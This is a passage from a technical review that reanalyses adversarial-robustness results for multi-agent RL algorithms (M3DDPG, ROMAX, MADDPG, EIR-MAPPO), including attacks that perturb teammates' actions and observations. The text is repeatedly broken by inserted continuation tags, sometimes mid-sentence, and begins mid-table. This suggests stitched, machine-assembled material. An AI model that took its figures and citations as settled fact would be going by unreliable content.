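| ROMAX | 0.560 / −1.093 | 0.428 / −0.936 | 0.132 / −0.477 | 1.120 |
| Prey's total | −2.361 | −2.047 | −1.173 | |

An algorithm's overall score is its predators' total plus its prey's total. For MADDPG that is 0.174 − 2.361 = −2.187. M3DDPG scores −1.533 and ROMAX scores −0.053.

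Sun and colleagues write that they tested each policy against the *other* algorithms, but these sums include each algorithm's pairings with itself. Without those pairings, the scores are −1.620, −1.174 and 0.292, so the ranking stays the same.

ROMAX's predators earned the most from every kind of prey, and its prey lost the least to every kind of predator. M3DDPG's prey also did better than MADDPG's against all three kinds of predator. M3DDPG's predators earned more than MADDPG's from MADDPG and M3DDPG prey, but less from ROMAX prey.

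(Two of the predators' averages are negative, which is odd, since predators in OpenAI's code only ever gain points. Sun and colleagues' version probably also penalizes distance from the prey, so these rewards can't be converted into a number of catches.)

### Physical deception, role by role

The table for physical deception gives the lone opponent's reward first in each cell and the cooperating team's second.

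| Opponent trained with | MADDPG team | M3DDPG team | ROMAX team | Opponent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | −0.795 / 0.482 | −0.689 / 0.248 | −0.814 / 0.338 | −2.298 |
| M3DDPG | −0.742 / 0.225 | −0.819 / 0.467 | −0.839 / 0.271 | −2.400 |
| ROMAX | −0.572 / 0.128 | −0.613 / 0.133 | −0.512 / 0.283 | −1.697 |
| Team's total | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.892 | |

The overall scores are −1.463 for MADDPG, −1.552 for M3DDPG and −0.805 for ROMAX, so M3DDPG comes last. Sun and colleagues suggest that M3DDPG's step size explains this, since a value tuned for one task may not suit another. But the gap between M3DDPG and MADDPG is only 0.09, and combining the standard errors of the individual cells gives an error of about 0.08 for that gap, so it may well be noise.

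ROMAX's lead over MADDPG is 0.658, of which 0.601 comes from its results as the lone opponent. The three methods' team totals differ by at most 0.057, with stated errors of 0.150 for MADDPG, 0.139 for M3DDPG and 0.033 for ROMAX. Pooling the three cells behind each total into one sample reproduces these errors, so they are not ordinary standard errors and mostly reflect how much a team's results vary across the three opponents. The cells' own standard errors imply an error of about 0.03 for each total and 0.04 for the difference between two totals. Even with these smaller errors, a gap of 0.057 is not convincing evidence that ROMAX trains better teams for this task.

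Even 0.03 is probably too small, because the 250 episodes in a cell come from only five trained teams and five trained opponents. All-pairs designs like this are still in use. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), for example, matches ten seeds against ten in a laser-tag game and five against five in car racing, but it tests the agents on levels they never saw in training.

### How much do agents still depend on familiar opponents?

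The deception table also makes it possible to separate a team's strength from its familiarity with its opponents. M3DDPG's teams score 0.467 against M3DDPG's opponents, 0.248 against MADDPG's and 0.133 against ROMAX's. MADDPG's teams score only 0.225 against M3DDPG's opponents, so weak opponents don't explain the 0.467. MADDPG's teams show nearly the same pattern, scoring 0.482 against their own algorithm's opponents and 0.128 against ROMAX's. Switching to each other's opponents lowers the reward of M3DDPG's teams by 47% and that of MADDPG's teams by 53%.

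For algorithms A and B, let $S_{AB}$ be the score of A's team against B's opponent. The average benefit of a familiar opponent is then

$$F=\tfrac12\big(S_{AA}+S_{BB}-S_{AB}-S_{BA}\big)$$

In F, each team and each opponent appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so F would be zero if each score were just the sum of the two sides' strengths. For MADDPG and M3DDPG, F is 0.24, about half of what either team earns against its usual kind of opponent. The dependence on training partners that M3DDPG was supposed to reduce is still present.

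ROMAX's teams also get some benefit from familiarity, although their results look steadier, with 0.283 against their own algorithm's opponents and 0.338 and 0.271 against the others. ROMAX's opponents are the toughest of the three, so without that benefit its teams would do worse against them than against the others. F is 0.15 for ROMAX paired with MADDPG and 0.17 for ROMAX paired with M3DDPG.

"Training partner" is slightly loose here. If every cell covers all 25 combinations of seeds, as Sun and colleagues describe, at most five combinations in a same-algorithm cell pair sides that trained together. The agents would then depend less on a particular partner than on the behavior that an algorithm tends to produce.

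These numbers also conflict with Li and colleagues' chart. In their version of physical deception, the team did best of all four pairings when it used M3DDPG against a MADDPG opponent. In Sun and colleagues' table, that pairing scores 0.248, well below both same-algorithm pairings. The two papers used different code and different discount factors, and Sun and colleagues don't report the step size they gave M3DDPG, so neither result refutes the other. But Sun and colleagues' implementation of physical deception did not reproduce the ranking that Li and colleagues found in all four of their tasks.

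The fairest comparison of M3DDPG with MADDPG uses opponents that neither trained with, which here are ROMAX's. The table gives each side's reward per step and its standard error.

| Role, always against ROMAX | MADDPG | M3DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Predators | 0.031 ± 0.020 | −0.043 ± 0.031 |
| Prey | −1.093 ± 0.037 | −0.936 ± 0.057 |
| Team in physical deception | 0.128 ± 0.019 | 0.133 ± 0.019 |
| Lone opponent in physical deception | −0.814 ± 0.032 | −0.839 ± 0.037 |

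M3DDPG performs better as the prey, somewhat worse as the predators, and no differently in physical deception. If it made agents generally more robust to others they had not trained with, these results should have been better.

### New predators against a fixed prey

Sun and colleagues also tested the algorithms against disruptive adversaries, in predator-prey only and with three seeds. They trained both sides with each algorithm until convergence, fixed the prey, and trained new predators with MADDPG to exploit it. The prey's return fell as the predators learned. Prey trained with ROMAX kept the highest return, while prey trained with M3DDPG and MADDPG performed similarly to each other.

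This doesn't strictly contradict Li and colleagues, who fixed the predators and trained a new prey. But M3DDPG's advantage under attack, the main evidence for its robustness, did not show up when another group ran a similar test on the other side of the same game. Sun and colleagues again suspect the step size, but they don't report repeating the test with several step sizes to check. Without that comparison, the result could be explained equally well by bad tuning or by M3DDPG not helping the prey much.

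The attack may also have been weaker than it could have been. Three predators that learn together are harder to train than the single opponent in Li and colleagues' test. Sun and colleagues don't say whether the new predators' reward was the exact negative of the prey's. With the usual rewards, the prey loses points for leaving the area but the predators gain none, so they have no incentive to drive it out.

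### What a win says about the worst case

Let $J(\theta,\pi)$ be the expected return of a fixed agent θ against an opponent π. Whatever opponent $\hat\pi$ a test uses,

$$\min_{\pi}J(\theta,\pi)\;\le\;J(\theta,\hat\pi)$$

so a test can only put a ceiling on the worst case. If agent A never scores below 5 in a tournament and agent B once scores 3, B's worst case is at most 3. A's could still be 1, against an opponent that nobody entered. Cross-play can therefore expose a fragile agent, and it is a sensible measure of how agents fare with strangers of the kinds included, but it can't establish that an agent's worst case is good.

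Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, make a related point. Two of them, Fei Fang and Yi Wu, had also worked on M3DDPG. In many zero-sum games strength is circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, so beating other policies need not mean being close to a Nash equilibrium. They therefore judge policies by *exploitability*, which for a pair of policies is

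$$\sum_{i=1}^{2}\;\max_{\pi_i'}\;V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})$$

where $V_i$ is side i's expected return. Each side in turn switches to its best reply while the other stays fixed. The sum is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

Chen and colleagues ran a far more demanding test than any in the M3DDPG or ROMAX papers. In a zero-sum version of predator-prey, they trained policies for 40 million steps and then trained best replies against those policies for 200 million. A single curve in their results required 27 best replies, one for each of three seeds at nine stages of training.

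In poker, the two kinds of test can give very different results. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, used a standard actor-critic method to train an agent on Leduc poker, a very small version of the game. A player computed with CFR+, an algorithm for finding equilibria, beat the agent by 0.72 per game from each of the two seats, 1.44 in total. An opponent trained specifically to exploit the agent won 4.46 over the two seats, and the exact best reply would have won 4.78. A player who acts at random does slightly better than the agent, losing 4.74 to its own exact best reply.

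A disruptive adversary is an attempt at this kind of best reply, so it gives better evidence about the worst case than cross-play does. But it is one opponent, and its strength depends on its training. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for Pokémon battles, notes that a trained best reply gives a lower bound on exploitability, which further training runs can tighten. If DDPG happened to train poorly against Li and colleagues' M3DDPG teams, those teams would look robust for that reason alone.

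An attacker trained against one agent is a poor test of another. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied a version of KataGo, a superhuman Go program, whose training had included positions from a known attack. It never lost to the original attacker. After the researchers trained that attacker further against the defended program, it won 92% of games, using 8% as much computation as the defence had. Li and colleagues were therefore right to train a new adversary for each fixed team.

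Using the same settings for every new attacker can also mislead. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained attackers with 432 different settings against each of six defences. Their attackers alter a single agent's observations, not other agents' actions. The strongest 5% of settings against one defence had little overlap with the strongest 5% against another. On a simulated walking robot, one defence kept a reward of 4,701 under the worst attacker of one type but only 1,624 under the worst of another. Andam and colleagues ended up using 2,328 attackers per agent, and they recommend looking at the lowest returns because an average can hide a catastrophic failure.

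## How did the policies fare in later tests, and with one compromised teammate?

The original papers never tested how far the return falls when the other agents' actions are shifted during play. *SAJA* comes close by attacking teams of three predators, trained with MADDPG or M3DDPG, in a version of predator-prey with continuous actions. At every step, the attacker picks one, two or all three predators at random and uses 20 gradient steps to search for a harmful change to their actions. Each action component can change by up to 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. The attacker doesn't change the prey's actions, so the test covers only deviations by teammates.

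### Small changes to a team's actions

The table shows the team's average reward per episode and, in brackets, the drop compared with no attack. In the last three rows, the attacker also changes the chosen predators' observations by up to 0.02.

| What the attacker changes | Predators attacked | MADDPG | M3DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 134.59 | 136.30 |
| Actions | 1 | 130.08 (3.4%) | 132.94 (2.5%) |
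| Actions | 2 | 128.85 (4.3%) | 133.14 (2.3%) |
| Actions | 3 | 129.74 (3.6%) | 129.45 (5.0%) |
| Observations and actions | 1 | 131.04 (2.6%) | 131.06 (3.8%) |
| Observations and actions | 2 | 128.50 (4.5%) | 127.76 (6.3%) |
| Observations and actions | 3 | 127.26 (5.4%) | 127.37 (6.6%) |

Under the action attack, the reward of M3DDPG's team fell less than that of MADDPG's when one or two predators were attacked, and more when all three were. These differences could easily be chance. Rewards vary by about 70 points from one episode to the next, and each average covers 2,500 episodes, so its standard error is about 1.4 points. The difference between two drops depends on four such averages, so its standard error is about 2.8 points, while the observed differences are only 1.2, 2.6 and 2.0 points. M3DDPG's team even scored higher with random noise in one predator's actions (138.81) than with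 no disturbance.

These errors cover only the variation between episodes. The five random seeds apply to the test runs, and the researchers apparently attacked one trained model per method. They also kept only defended models whose ordinary reward was comparable to or higher than the plain version's, so the results can't show whether minimax training lowers reward in normal play.

The bigger problem is that this version of M3DDPG had little training against perturbations as large as the attack's. Besides departing from the original algorithm with a shared critic and joint perturbation, it used a perturbation setting of 0.001, a fiftieth of the attack's 0.05. The paper calls this setting a budget, but the algorithm multiplies it by the raw gradient, so it is a step size rather than a radius. The training perturbation reaches a length of 0.05 only where the gradient of Q has a length of 50.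 The team earns about 5.4 points per step, which at the paper's discount factor of 0.85 puts Q at roughly 36. With a gradient of 50, shifting the actions by 0.1 could change Q by about 5. That may happen just before a collision but is unlikely in most situations. The test is therefore weak evidence of what training with a radius of 0.05 would achieve.

The attack is also weaker than its 20 steps suggest. It maximizes

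$$L=-0.01\,Q+0.99\,\|a-a^{(0)}\|$$

where $a^{(0)}$ is the original action. At the start a equals $a^{(0)}$, so the distance term has no direction and Q alone decides which way each component moves. From then on the distance term keeps pushing the same way. Q can reverse a component only if its slope there exceeds about 40 to 70, depending on how many predators are under attack. The later steps thus mostly lengthen the first one, and the attack probably has the same blind spots as a one-step perturbation. It is short-sighted as well. The paper acknowledges that a better attacker might accept less immediate harm in order to lure the agents into a trap.

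### Do better policies help the attacker?

M3DDPG's percentage losses under the joint attack are larger than MADDPG's in all three rows. The researchers see the same pattern in two other defended teams. They conclude that robust training can make a model more vulnerable, because better-trained networks give the attacker more accurate gradients.

For M3DDPG, the table hardly supports this. Under the joint attack, the two teams' rewards are almost the same, at 131.06 and 131.04 with one predator attacked and 127.37 and 127.26 with three. M3DDPG's losses look larger because its unattacked reward was 1.7 points higher, a gap smaller than the standard error of about 2. Measured from MADDPG's unattacked reward, M3DDPG's losses with one, two and three predators attacked would be 2.6%, 5.1% and 5.4%, against MADDPG's 2.6%, 4.5% and 5.4%.

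Stronger support comes from FACMAC, an algorithm that combines the agents' individual Q-values into one team value. Its three predators had a reward of 194.66 without an attack, and the joint attack reduced it by between 5.2% and 9.9%. A team of six MADDPG predators that had learned very little, with a reward of 33.67, lost at most 2.4%. But random changes to the observations, which use no gradients, also reduced the FACMAC team's reward by between 4.4% and 7.2%, and accurate gradients can't explain that part of the loss. A team that has learned to intercept precisely loses more reward when its aim is slightly off.

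### Corrupted observations

M3DDPG was designed to handle shifted actions, and it trains with accurate observations. It still serves as a baseline in research on observation errors. In *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, Han, Su and colleagues (2022) developed the RMA3C algorithm, which gives every agent an adversary network that alters its observations within a fixed bound. They saved the trained adversaries and used them to disturb MADDPG and M3DDPG in both training and testing. The table gives the average reward per episode in four particle environments. Exchange target, like cooperative navigation, is a fully cooperative task.

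| Task | MADDPG, no attack | M3DDPG, no attack | MADDPG, attacked | M3DDPG, attacked | RMA3C, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | −388.59 | −390.94 | −537.56 | −515.85 | −400.82 |
| Exchange target | −45.79 | −39.55 | −71.65 | −70.68 | −50.23 |
| Keep-away | −8.80 | −8.54 | −14.72 | −13.51 | −9.64 |
| Physical deception | 3.03 | 2.12 | −0.95 | −0.70 | 1.23 |

Against trained adversaries, M3DDPG did better than MADDPG in all four tasks, but its gain over MADDPG was only 5% to 24% of RMA3C's. When random noise replaced the adversaries, M3DDPG did better than MADDPG in three of the four tasks, again by small margins.

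Even these margins may not be reliable, depending on what the reported spreads measure. In cooperative navigation, the spread is about 73 points for both methods. M3DDPG's 22-point lead is far outside the error if that is the spread across single episodes. But if it is the spread across the ten runs behind each average, the standard error of the difference is about 33 points, and the lead could be due to chance. The adversaries were also trained against RMA3C's agents rather than M3DDPG's, so an attacker trained against M3DDPG could do more damage.

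A small benefit would make sense, and one also appeared in the comparison of M3DDPG with ERNIE. A teammate that misjudges its position pushes in a slightly wrong direction, and M3DDPG prepares the other agents for small deviations like this. It does not prepare an agent for errors in its own observation. A small observation error can also cause a large deviation in a teammate's action. Near a point where the teammate switches from one landmark to another, its push might change by 10 for each unit of change in its observation. An error of 0.05 would then change the push by 0.5, five times a perturbation radius of 0.1.

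### Is the worst case too pessimistic for a team?

Wang and Wu (2019), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies*, have the opposite worry, that M3DDPG trains agents for far more hostile conditions than they will meet. They made three variants each of keep-away, predator-prey and cooperative navigation. The predator-prey variants differ in how fast the agents can move and accelerate, and the other games' variants differ in the wind. The agents aren't told which variant they are in. Wang and Wu's method, PAMADDPG, learns separate policies for each variant and a recurrent network that picks one from what the agent has observed so far, whereas MADDPG and M3DDPG learn one policy per agent.

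In cooperative navigation M3DDPG scored lowest of the three. Wang and Wu blame its assumption that all the other agents are adversaries, which is unrealistic in a fully cooperative game. But they had also changed M3DDPG's objective to

$$J_i(\theta_i)=\min_{c,\;a_j\,(j\neq i)}\mathbb{E}\left[R_i\right]$$

where c is the variant of the game. MADDPG trained on the average over the variants, and the test drew variants at random. An agent that prepares for the worst possible wind will tend to score lower over random winds even if it trusts its teammates completely. The result mixes pessimism about partners with pessimism about the weather.

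Where M3DDPG keeps its own objective, the problem mostly disappears. Without an attack, Han and colleagues found that it performed within 1% of MADDPG in cooperative navigation and better than MADDPG in exchange target. In the tests of R-MADDPG, M3DDPG also succeeded in nearly every episode of cooperative navigation when the rewards had no noise. However, the failures to converge at larger step sizes happened in fully cooperative games. M3DDPG can therefore be too pessimistic for a team, but this seems to depend on how far it perturbs teammates' actions, and many users choose a step size small enough to avoid the problem.

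PAMADDPG outperformed both MADDPG and M3DDPG in the two games with opponents. By Wang and Wu's description of the scores, PAMADDPG did better against M3DDPG than against MADDPG in predator-prey, but the reverse was true in keep-away. This is evidence against their suggestion that M3DDPG suits predator-prey better than keep-away because predator-prey is more competitive. M3DDPG's agents seem to have specialized in the predator-prey variant with the highest accelerations, where they slightly outscored PAMADDPG.

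### Small changes by everyone, or a large change by one

None of these tests puts a teammate under an attacker's control for a whole episode. A robot with a fault, or one that someone has hacked, may do anything at all, while the rest of the team behaves normally. Write $\mu_j$ for the action that teammate j's actor chooses. The fixed-length version of M3DDPG prepares agent i for the set

$$\mathcal{U}_{\text{all}}=\big\{a_{-i}:\;\|a_j-\mu_j\|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } j\neq i\big\}$$

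An attacker who controls one teammate chooses from

$$\mathcal{U}_{\text{one}}=\big\{a_{-i}:\;a_j=\mu_j\ \text{ for all but one } j\neq i\big\}$$

The two sets overlap only where a single teammate deviates by no more than ε, so a high guaranteed return over one implies very little about the return over the other.

An invented example shows how this can mislead training. Agent 1 has three teammates, each of which normally contributes an effort of 1 but can contribute anything from 0 to 1. A shared plan earns 4 points for each unit of effort any teammate contributes. A partner plan relies only on teammate 2 and earns 12 points per unit of its effort. Working alone earns 7 points.

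| Plan | All as expected | All short by 0.1 | Worst single teammate at 0 | All at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 12 | 10.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Partner | 12 | 10.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Alone | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

With the same radius ε for every teammate, M3DDPG's objective values the shared plan and the partner plan equally, at 12(1 − ε) for any ε up to 1, even though the partner plan collapses if teammate 2 is compromised. Above ε ≈ 0.42, the agent abandons both plans and works alone for 7 points, although the shared plan would still earn 8 with a compromised teammate. ROMAX does a little better if its radius limits the combined Euclidean deviation. At ε = 0.1, the worst case is then 11.3 for the shared plan and 10.8 for the partner plan, so the agent would prefer the shared plan, which spreads its risk.

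Another way to defend against a compromised teammate is to identify it. An attacker usually controls the same agent for a whole episode, so that agent's behavior eventually shows that it is compromised. The others can then stop relying on it while still working with each other. M3DDPG's agents get no chance to learn this, because the shifted actions used in their training are never carried out in the game.

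### One teammate under an attacker's control

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* builds its method around that idea. In computing, a Byzantine failure is one where a component may behave in any way and the others can't tell which component it is. The paper gives each agent a hidden type $\theta_i$, which is 1 if an attacker controls the agent and 0 otherwise. In an ordinary cooperative game, all types are 0. The paper treats M3DDPG and ROMAX as the case where all types are 1, and considers them too conservative because an attacker is unlikely to control every agent. That description fits M3DDPG's unrestricted objective, but with the small step sizes that people use in practice, its many imaginary adversaries do very little harm.

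One way to handle unknown types is to find the policy with the best average over them, assuming the worst attacker for each type:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi}V_\theta(s)\Big]$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the attacker's policy and p(θ) is the probability of each type before the game starts. The paper's method, EIR-MAPPO, replaces p(θ) with p(θ | H), the probability given H, everything the agent has seen so far. A recurrent network estimates this probability, and the policy takes the estimate as an input. An attacker controls one randomly chosen agent in half of the training episodes, and the rest have no attacker. As evidence about the types accumulates, a policy that uses the updated probabilities does at least as well against the worst attacker as one that averages over the initial probabilities.

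The tests use a repeated coordination game for two agents, a foraging game in which four agents must cooperate to collect food, and a StarCraft battle of four marines against three. The researchers trained each method with five seeds, then fixed the policies and trained a separate attacker for every agent on every team. This makes 20 attacks per method in the foraging game and in StarCraft. A compromised marine can't shoot its own side, so it can only do nothing useful and mislead the others.

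EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest rewards the researchers considered achievable under attack, which were 50 in the coordination game, 1.0 in foraging and 20 in StarCraft. It did about as well as a version that is told which agent is compromised. The paper reports that the other methods, including M3DDPG, were far behind in all three games, though it shows their scores only in charts. EIR-MAPPO beat the baselines by 5.81% in the coordination game, 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% in StarCraft, averaged over trained attackers, randomly acting teammates, noisy observations and attackers borrowed from other algorithms.

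In the StarCraft replays, M3DDPG's team failed because two marines followed their compromised teammate away from the fight, leaving the last one to face three enemies alone. MADDPG's marines made the same mistake. Following a teammate is probably useful in ordinary training, and an agent trained with small perturbations has no reason to stop doing it.

M3DDPG was unlikely to do well in these games because their actions are discrete. The paper's version perturbs action probabilities, by only 0.01 in StarCraft. A compromised marine can swap one action for another, which changes a probability from 0 to 1, a hundred times as much.

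Deterministic actors do badly in the coordination game, just as they do in matching pennies. In one state the two agents score if they choose the same action, and in the other if they choose different ones. Over 100 rounds, a deterministic agent scores 0 in the worst case, while an agent that flips a coin scores 50 on average. For this reason, the paper advises against combining its method with MADDPG.

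EIR-MAPPO's lead doesn't show how much M3DDPG's perturbations help, because the two methods differ in almost every respect. EIR-MAPPO is trained against the kind of attacker it is later tested on, uses a history of its teammates' actions and builds on MAPPO. The researchers also saved the version of the model that performed best against the attacker during training without losing cooperative reward. MADDPG is a fairer comparison for M3DDPG, and the paper describes both as failing in the same way.

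RMAAC, which He and colleagues designed in 2023 for corrupted observations, withstood observation noise but not a compromised teammate. EIR-MAPPO withstood both, though it was trained without observation noise. The paper's explanation is that wrong observations do harm by causing wrong actions, so a team that can handle wrong actions is already partly protected.

The objective of all these attackers is to make the team do as badly as possible. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) drops that assumption as well. It models a continuous range of attackers with different objectives, and groups the attackers' policies by how they perform against a reference team.

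### Does robustness carry over from one disturbance to another?

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this question on a much larger scale. They trained MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO for teams of dissimilar agents, on 18 tasks involving robot hands, drone swarms, traffic lights and power grids. Combining the 18 tasks with 34 variants of the training settings, 27 test conditions and 5 random seeds gave 82,620 experiments. One test condition has no disturbance. Thirteen measure robustness by disturbing the team throughout the episode. The other 13 measure resilience, the ability to recover, by starting the team in the state a disturbance left it in and then letting it continue undisturbed.

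Of the 13 disturbances, six affect observations, six affect actions and one changes the environment. Half of the disturbances to observations and actions affect every agent a little, and half affect a single agent more strongly. For actions, the disturbed policy is

$$\varepsilon\,\hat\pi+(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi$$

where π is the agent's own policy and $\hat\pi$ is random or hostile. The weight ε is 0.1 when all agents are affected and 0.2 when only one is. Even in the single-agent case, then, the agent's own policy keeps 80% of the weight, which is much milder than the full control in the StarCraft battle.

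Li, Mao and colleagues conclude that robustness doesn't carry over between disturbances of all agents and disturbances of one, and they use this to explain M3DDPG's failures against a single strong attacker. The conclusion fits the argument about the two sets of actions, but the statistical evidence is weaker than the number of experiments suggests. They measured how strongly performance under one disturbance correlates with performance under another, then tested whether the correlations differ with the number of agents disturbed. The result, F = 4.36, is barely significant at the 5% level. Its degrees of freedom imply 144 correlations, yet 12 kinds of disturbance form only 66 distinct pairs. If the test counted each pair twice, the correct F is about 2, which isn't significant. The contrast between disturbances of observations, actions and environment is better supported, because its F of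 9.53 would fall to about 4.7 and remain significant. Even so, lower correlations between these types don't rule out some robustness carrying over.

The policies behind these correlations were all trained without disturbances, and M3DDPG wasn't among the algorithms. The study therefore shows how robustness varies among ordinary policies, but not what happens when policies trained against one disturbance are tested on another. It cites EIR-MAPPO as a method that handles disturbed actions but remains vulnerable to disturbed observations, although the paper that introduced EIR-MAPPO reports the opposite.

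MADDPG, which M3DDPG extends, coped better with disturbed actions than MAPPO and HAPPO did, but worse with disturbed observations. The researchers attribute its tolerance of disturbed actions to exploration noise, which MADDPG adds to its actions until the end of training, while the policies of the other two become nearly deterministic as they converge. M3DDPG inherits this noise, so some of its own tolerance may come from the noise rather than the minimax updates. The explanation is plausible but untested. When the researchers varied the amount of noise, more of it helped MADDPG in some tasks and hurt it in others. They credit MAPPO's and HAPPO's resistance to disturbed observations to a centralized critic, which is less convincing because MADDPG has one too.

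Under mild disturbances, the policies that cooperated best were usually also the most robust, but this link weakened as the disturbances did more damage. The action attacks on predators were mild, reducing the teams' performance by 5% or less, so an algorithm can look robust to them just because it has learned the task well.

How well an algorithm learns the task depends heavily on hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as learning rates and network size. In 9 of the 18 tasks, these settings affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did. A higher learning rate for the critic than for the actor usually helped, as did Leaky ReLU units, which let a little of a negative input through. Sharing one network among all agents, as many MAPPO implementations do, usually hurt. Choosing the best settings for each task raised cooperative reward by 52.60%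 on average, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of tuning, because one of the recommended settings, early stopping, saves whichever version of the model scores best on the same three measures, so the saved version can't score worse than the final one.

Even so, such gains are much larger than the difference of a few percent between M3DDPG and MADDPG under attack in predator-prey. They also cast doubt on comparisons where one method had better settings than another. In the compromised-teammate tests, for example, M3DDPG's actors and critics used the same learning rate, contrary to the larger study's advice.

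Li, Mao and colleagues also tested whether tuning helps algorithms designed for robustness. They used ERNIE, which penalizes sensitivity to small changes, rather than M3DDPG. Settings tuned for the ordinary algorithms raised ERNIE's cooperative reward by 89.43%, its robustness by 65.83% and its resilience by 82.96%. Because this test compared tuned ERNIE with default ERNIE, it does not show how much adversarial training adds to an equally well-tuned ordinary algorithm.

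## Why are the gains in particle environments modest?

In papers that report numbers, M3DDPG usually beats MADDPG by a few percent or not at all. ROMAX has a larger lead in predator-prey, but only one paper reports it. At least seven explanations for the modest gains are plausible, and several could be true at once. No experiment has isolated any of them, so the case for each rests on calculation and indirect evidence.

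### Small changes may cost little in the first place

A defence can recover only the reward that an attack removes. If shifting the other agents' actions by ε lowers an ordinary MADDPG agent's reward by 3%, even a perfect defence gains only about 3% in that test.

The physics of the particle environments can show how much a shift matters. At each step, OpenAI's code takes a quarter off every moving disc's velocity and then adds the effect of the force F on it:

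$$v_{t+1}=(1-0.25)\,v_t+0.1\,\frac{F_t}{m},\qquad p_{t+1}=p_t+0.1\,v_{t+1}$$

Here v is velocity, p is position, 0.1 is the length of a time step and m is the mass, which is 1. (OpenRL, a later reinforcement learning library, has a copy of this code with the same velocity update.) If the force changes by ΔF and stays changed, the velocity shifts until the damping balances the extra force:

$$\Delta v=\frac{0.1\,\Delta F}{0.25\,m}=0.4\,\Delta F$$

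About three quarters of this shift happens within five steps. Over a 25-step episode, the disc ends up 0.88ΔF from where it would have been.

The force is the agent's push, from −1 to 1 along each axis, multiplied by a scale. The scale is 3 for predators, 4 for the prey, and 5 in cooperative navigation, keep-away and physical deception. The table gives the final change in speed and the total displacement caused by a constant error in the push throughout an episode, ignoring speed limits.

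| Change in push | Predator: speed, displacement | Prey: speed, displacement | Other games: speed, displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0012, 0.0026 | 0.0016, 0.0035 | 0.002, 0.0044 |
| 0.01 | 0.012, 0.026 | 0.016, 0.035 | 0.02, 0.044 |
| 0.1 | 0.12, 0.26 | 0.16, 0.35 | 0.2, 0.44 |

The agents start in a square with sides of length 2, and a predator catches the prey when their centres are less than 0.125 apart. A change of 0.001 is negligible. A change of 0.01 must last the whole episode to move a predator by a fifth of the catching distance. Over the same period, a change of 0.1 moves it by about twice the catching distance, so the physics alone doesn't make a change of that size harmless.

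Two things shrink it. Predators have a top speed of 1.0 and the prey of 1.3. A predator's full push would take it to 1.2, so any push above 0.83 already produces the top speed, and weakening a full push by 0.1 doesn't slow a predator that is already moving that fast. (A sideways shift of 0.1 still turns it by about 6 degrees.)

The larger effect is that agents see where they are and correct their course. Suppose an actor in cooperative navigation pushes towards its landmark with a strength five times its distance from it. Under a constant sideways shift of 0.1, it comes to rest where its push cancels the shift, at a distance of 0.02, far less than the 0.44 in the table. An attacker that reversed the shift in time with the agent's corrections could drive it out to about 0.05.

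Small changes to actions matter even less in covert communication, where the agents don't move. Bob's error is the squared distance between his output and the message, which is a list of zeros with a single 1. Outputting the wrong message gives an error of 2, while a perturbation of length 0.1 to a perfect output gives an error of 0.01.

The measurements are consistent with the physics, since the action attack in *SAJA* never reduced the MADDPG predators' reward by more than 4.3%. Ackermann, Osa and colleagues (2019) also remark in *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* that agents in these environments often don't affect each other strongly. This matters particularly for M3DDPG, because its perturbations change an actor's update only where the value of the agent's action depends on the others' simultaneous actions.

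However, the attack in *SAJA* was weak, and small shifts matter more in some situations than in open movement. For example, a small shift can decide the outcome when two agents in keep-away push head-on. Suppose one pushes with 1 and the other with 0.9. By the same physics, the stronger agent drives the other back at a speed of 0.1 and gains 0.22 over an episode, more than twice the distance between their centres.

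Researchers should measure how vulnerable plain MADDPG is before adding any defence. They can train it, then train an attacker that may shift the other agents' actions by at most ε, and plot the drop in return for ε from 0.001 to 1. The drop at the ε used in minimax training is roughly the most that such training could recover against attacks of that size. This limit does not apply to gains in cross-play, where the other agents can take any action.

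### The shifted action may not exist in the game

If agents choose from a few discrete options, a slightly shifted action may be one that no agent can take. The critic then evaluates situations that never occur, and training against them might not improve the actor.

Whether a small perturbation affects an agent's movement depends on a setting in OpenAI's environment. By default, the environment takes five weights from each mobile agent and turns the differences between them into a push, so small shifts in the weights still affect its movement. Another setting replaces the largest weight with 1 and the rest with 0 before the agent moves, so a perturbation has no effect unless it changes which weight is largest. If the two largest weights are 0.70 and 0.15, that requires a perturbation of length at least 0.39.

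Many implementations treat the actions as discrete. For example, the Chinese textbook chapter *第 21 章 多智能体强化学习进阶* ("Advanced multi-agent reinforcement learning") trains MADDPG with the noisy softmax and provides a function that converts the actor's scores into a single action.

Even in the default mode, much of a perturbation can have no effect on movement. Movement depends only on the differences between opposite weights, so three of the five independent directions in which the weights can change do not affect it. On average, 60% of the squared length of a random perturbation lies in those three directions. A good critic would have learned to ignore most of them, so less of a perturbation along its gradient would be wasted.

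Shifts between discrete options might still be useful if the critic's output is roughly linear between them. Two one-hot actions are 1.41 apart, so a shift of 0.1 covers 7% of the way from one to the other. With a roughly linear critic, the shifted value is about the average value when the other agent switches options 7% of the time, which is a sensible thing to prepare for. But a critic trained only on one-hot actions need not be linear between them.

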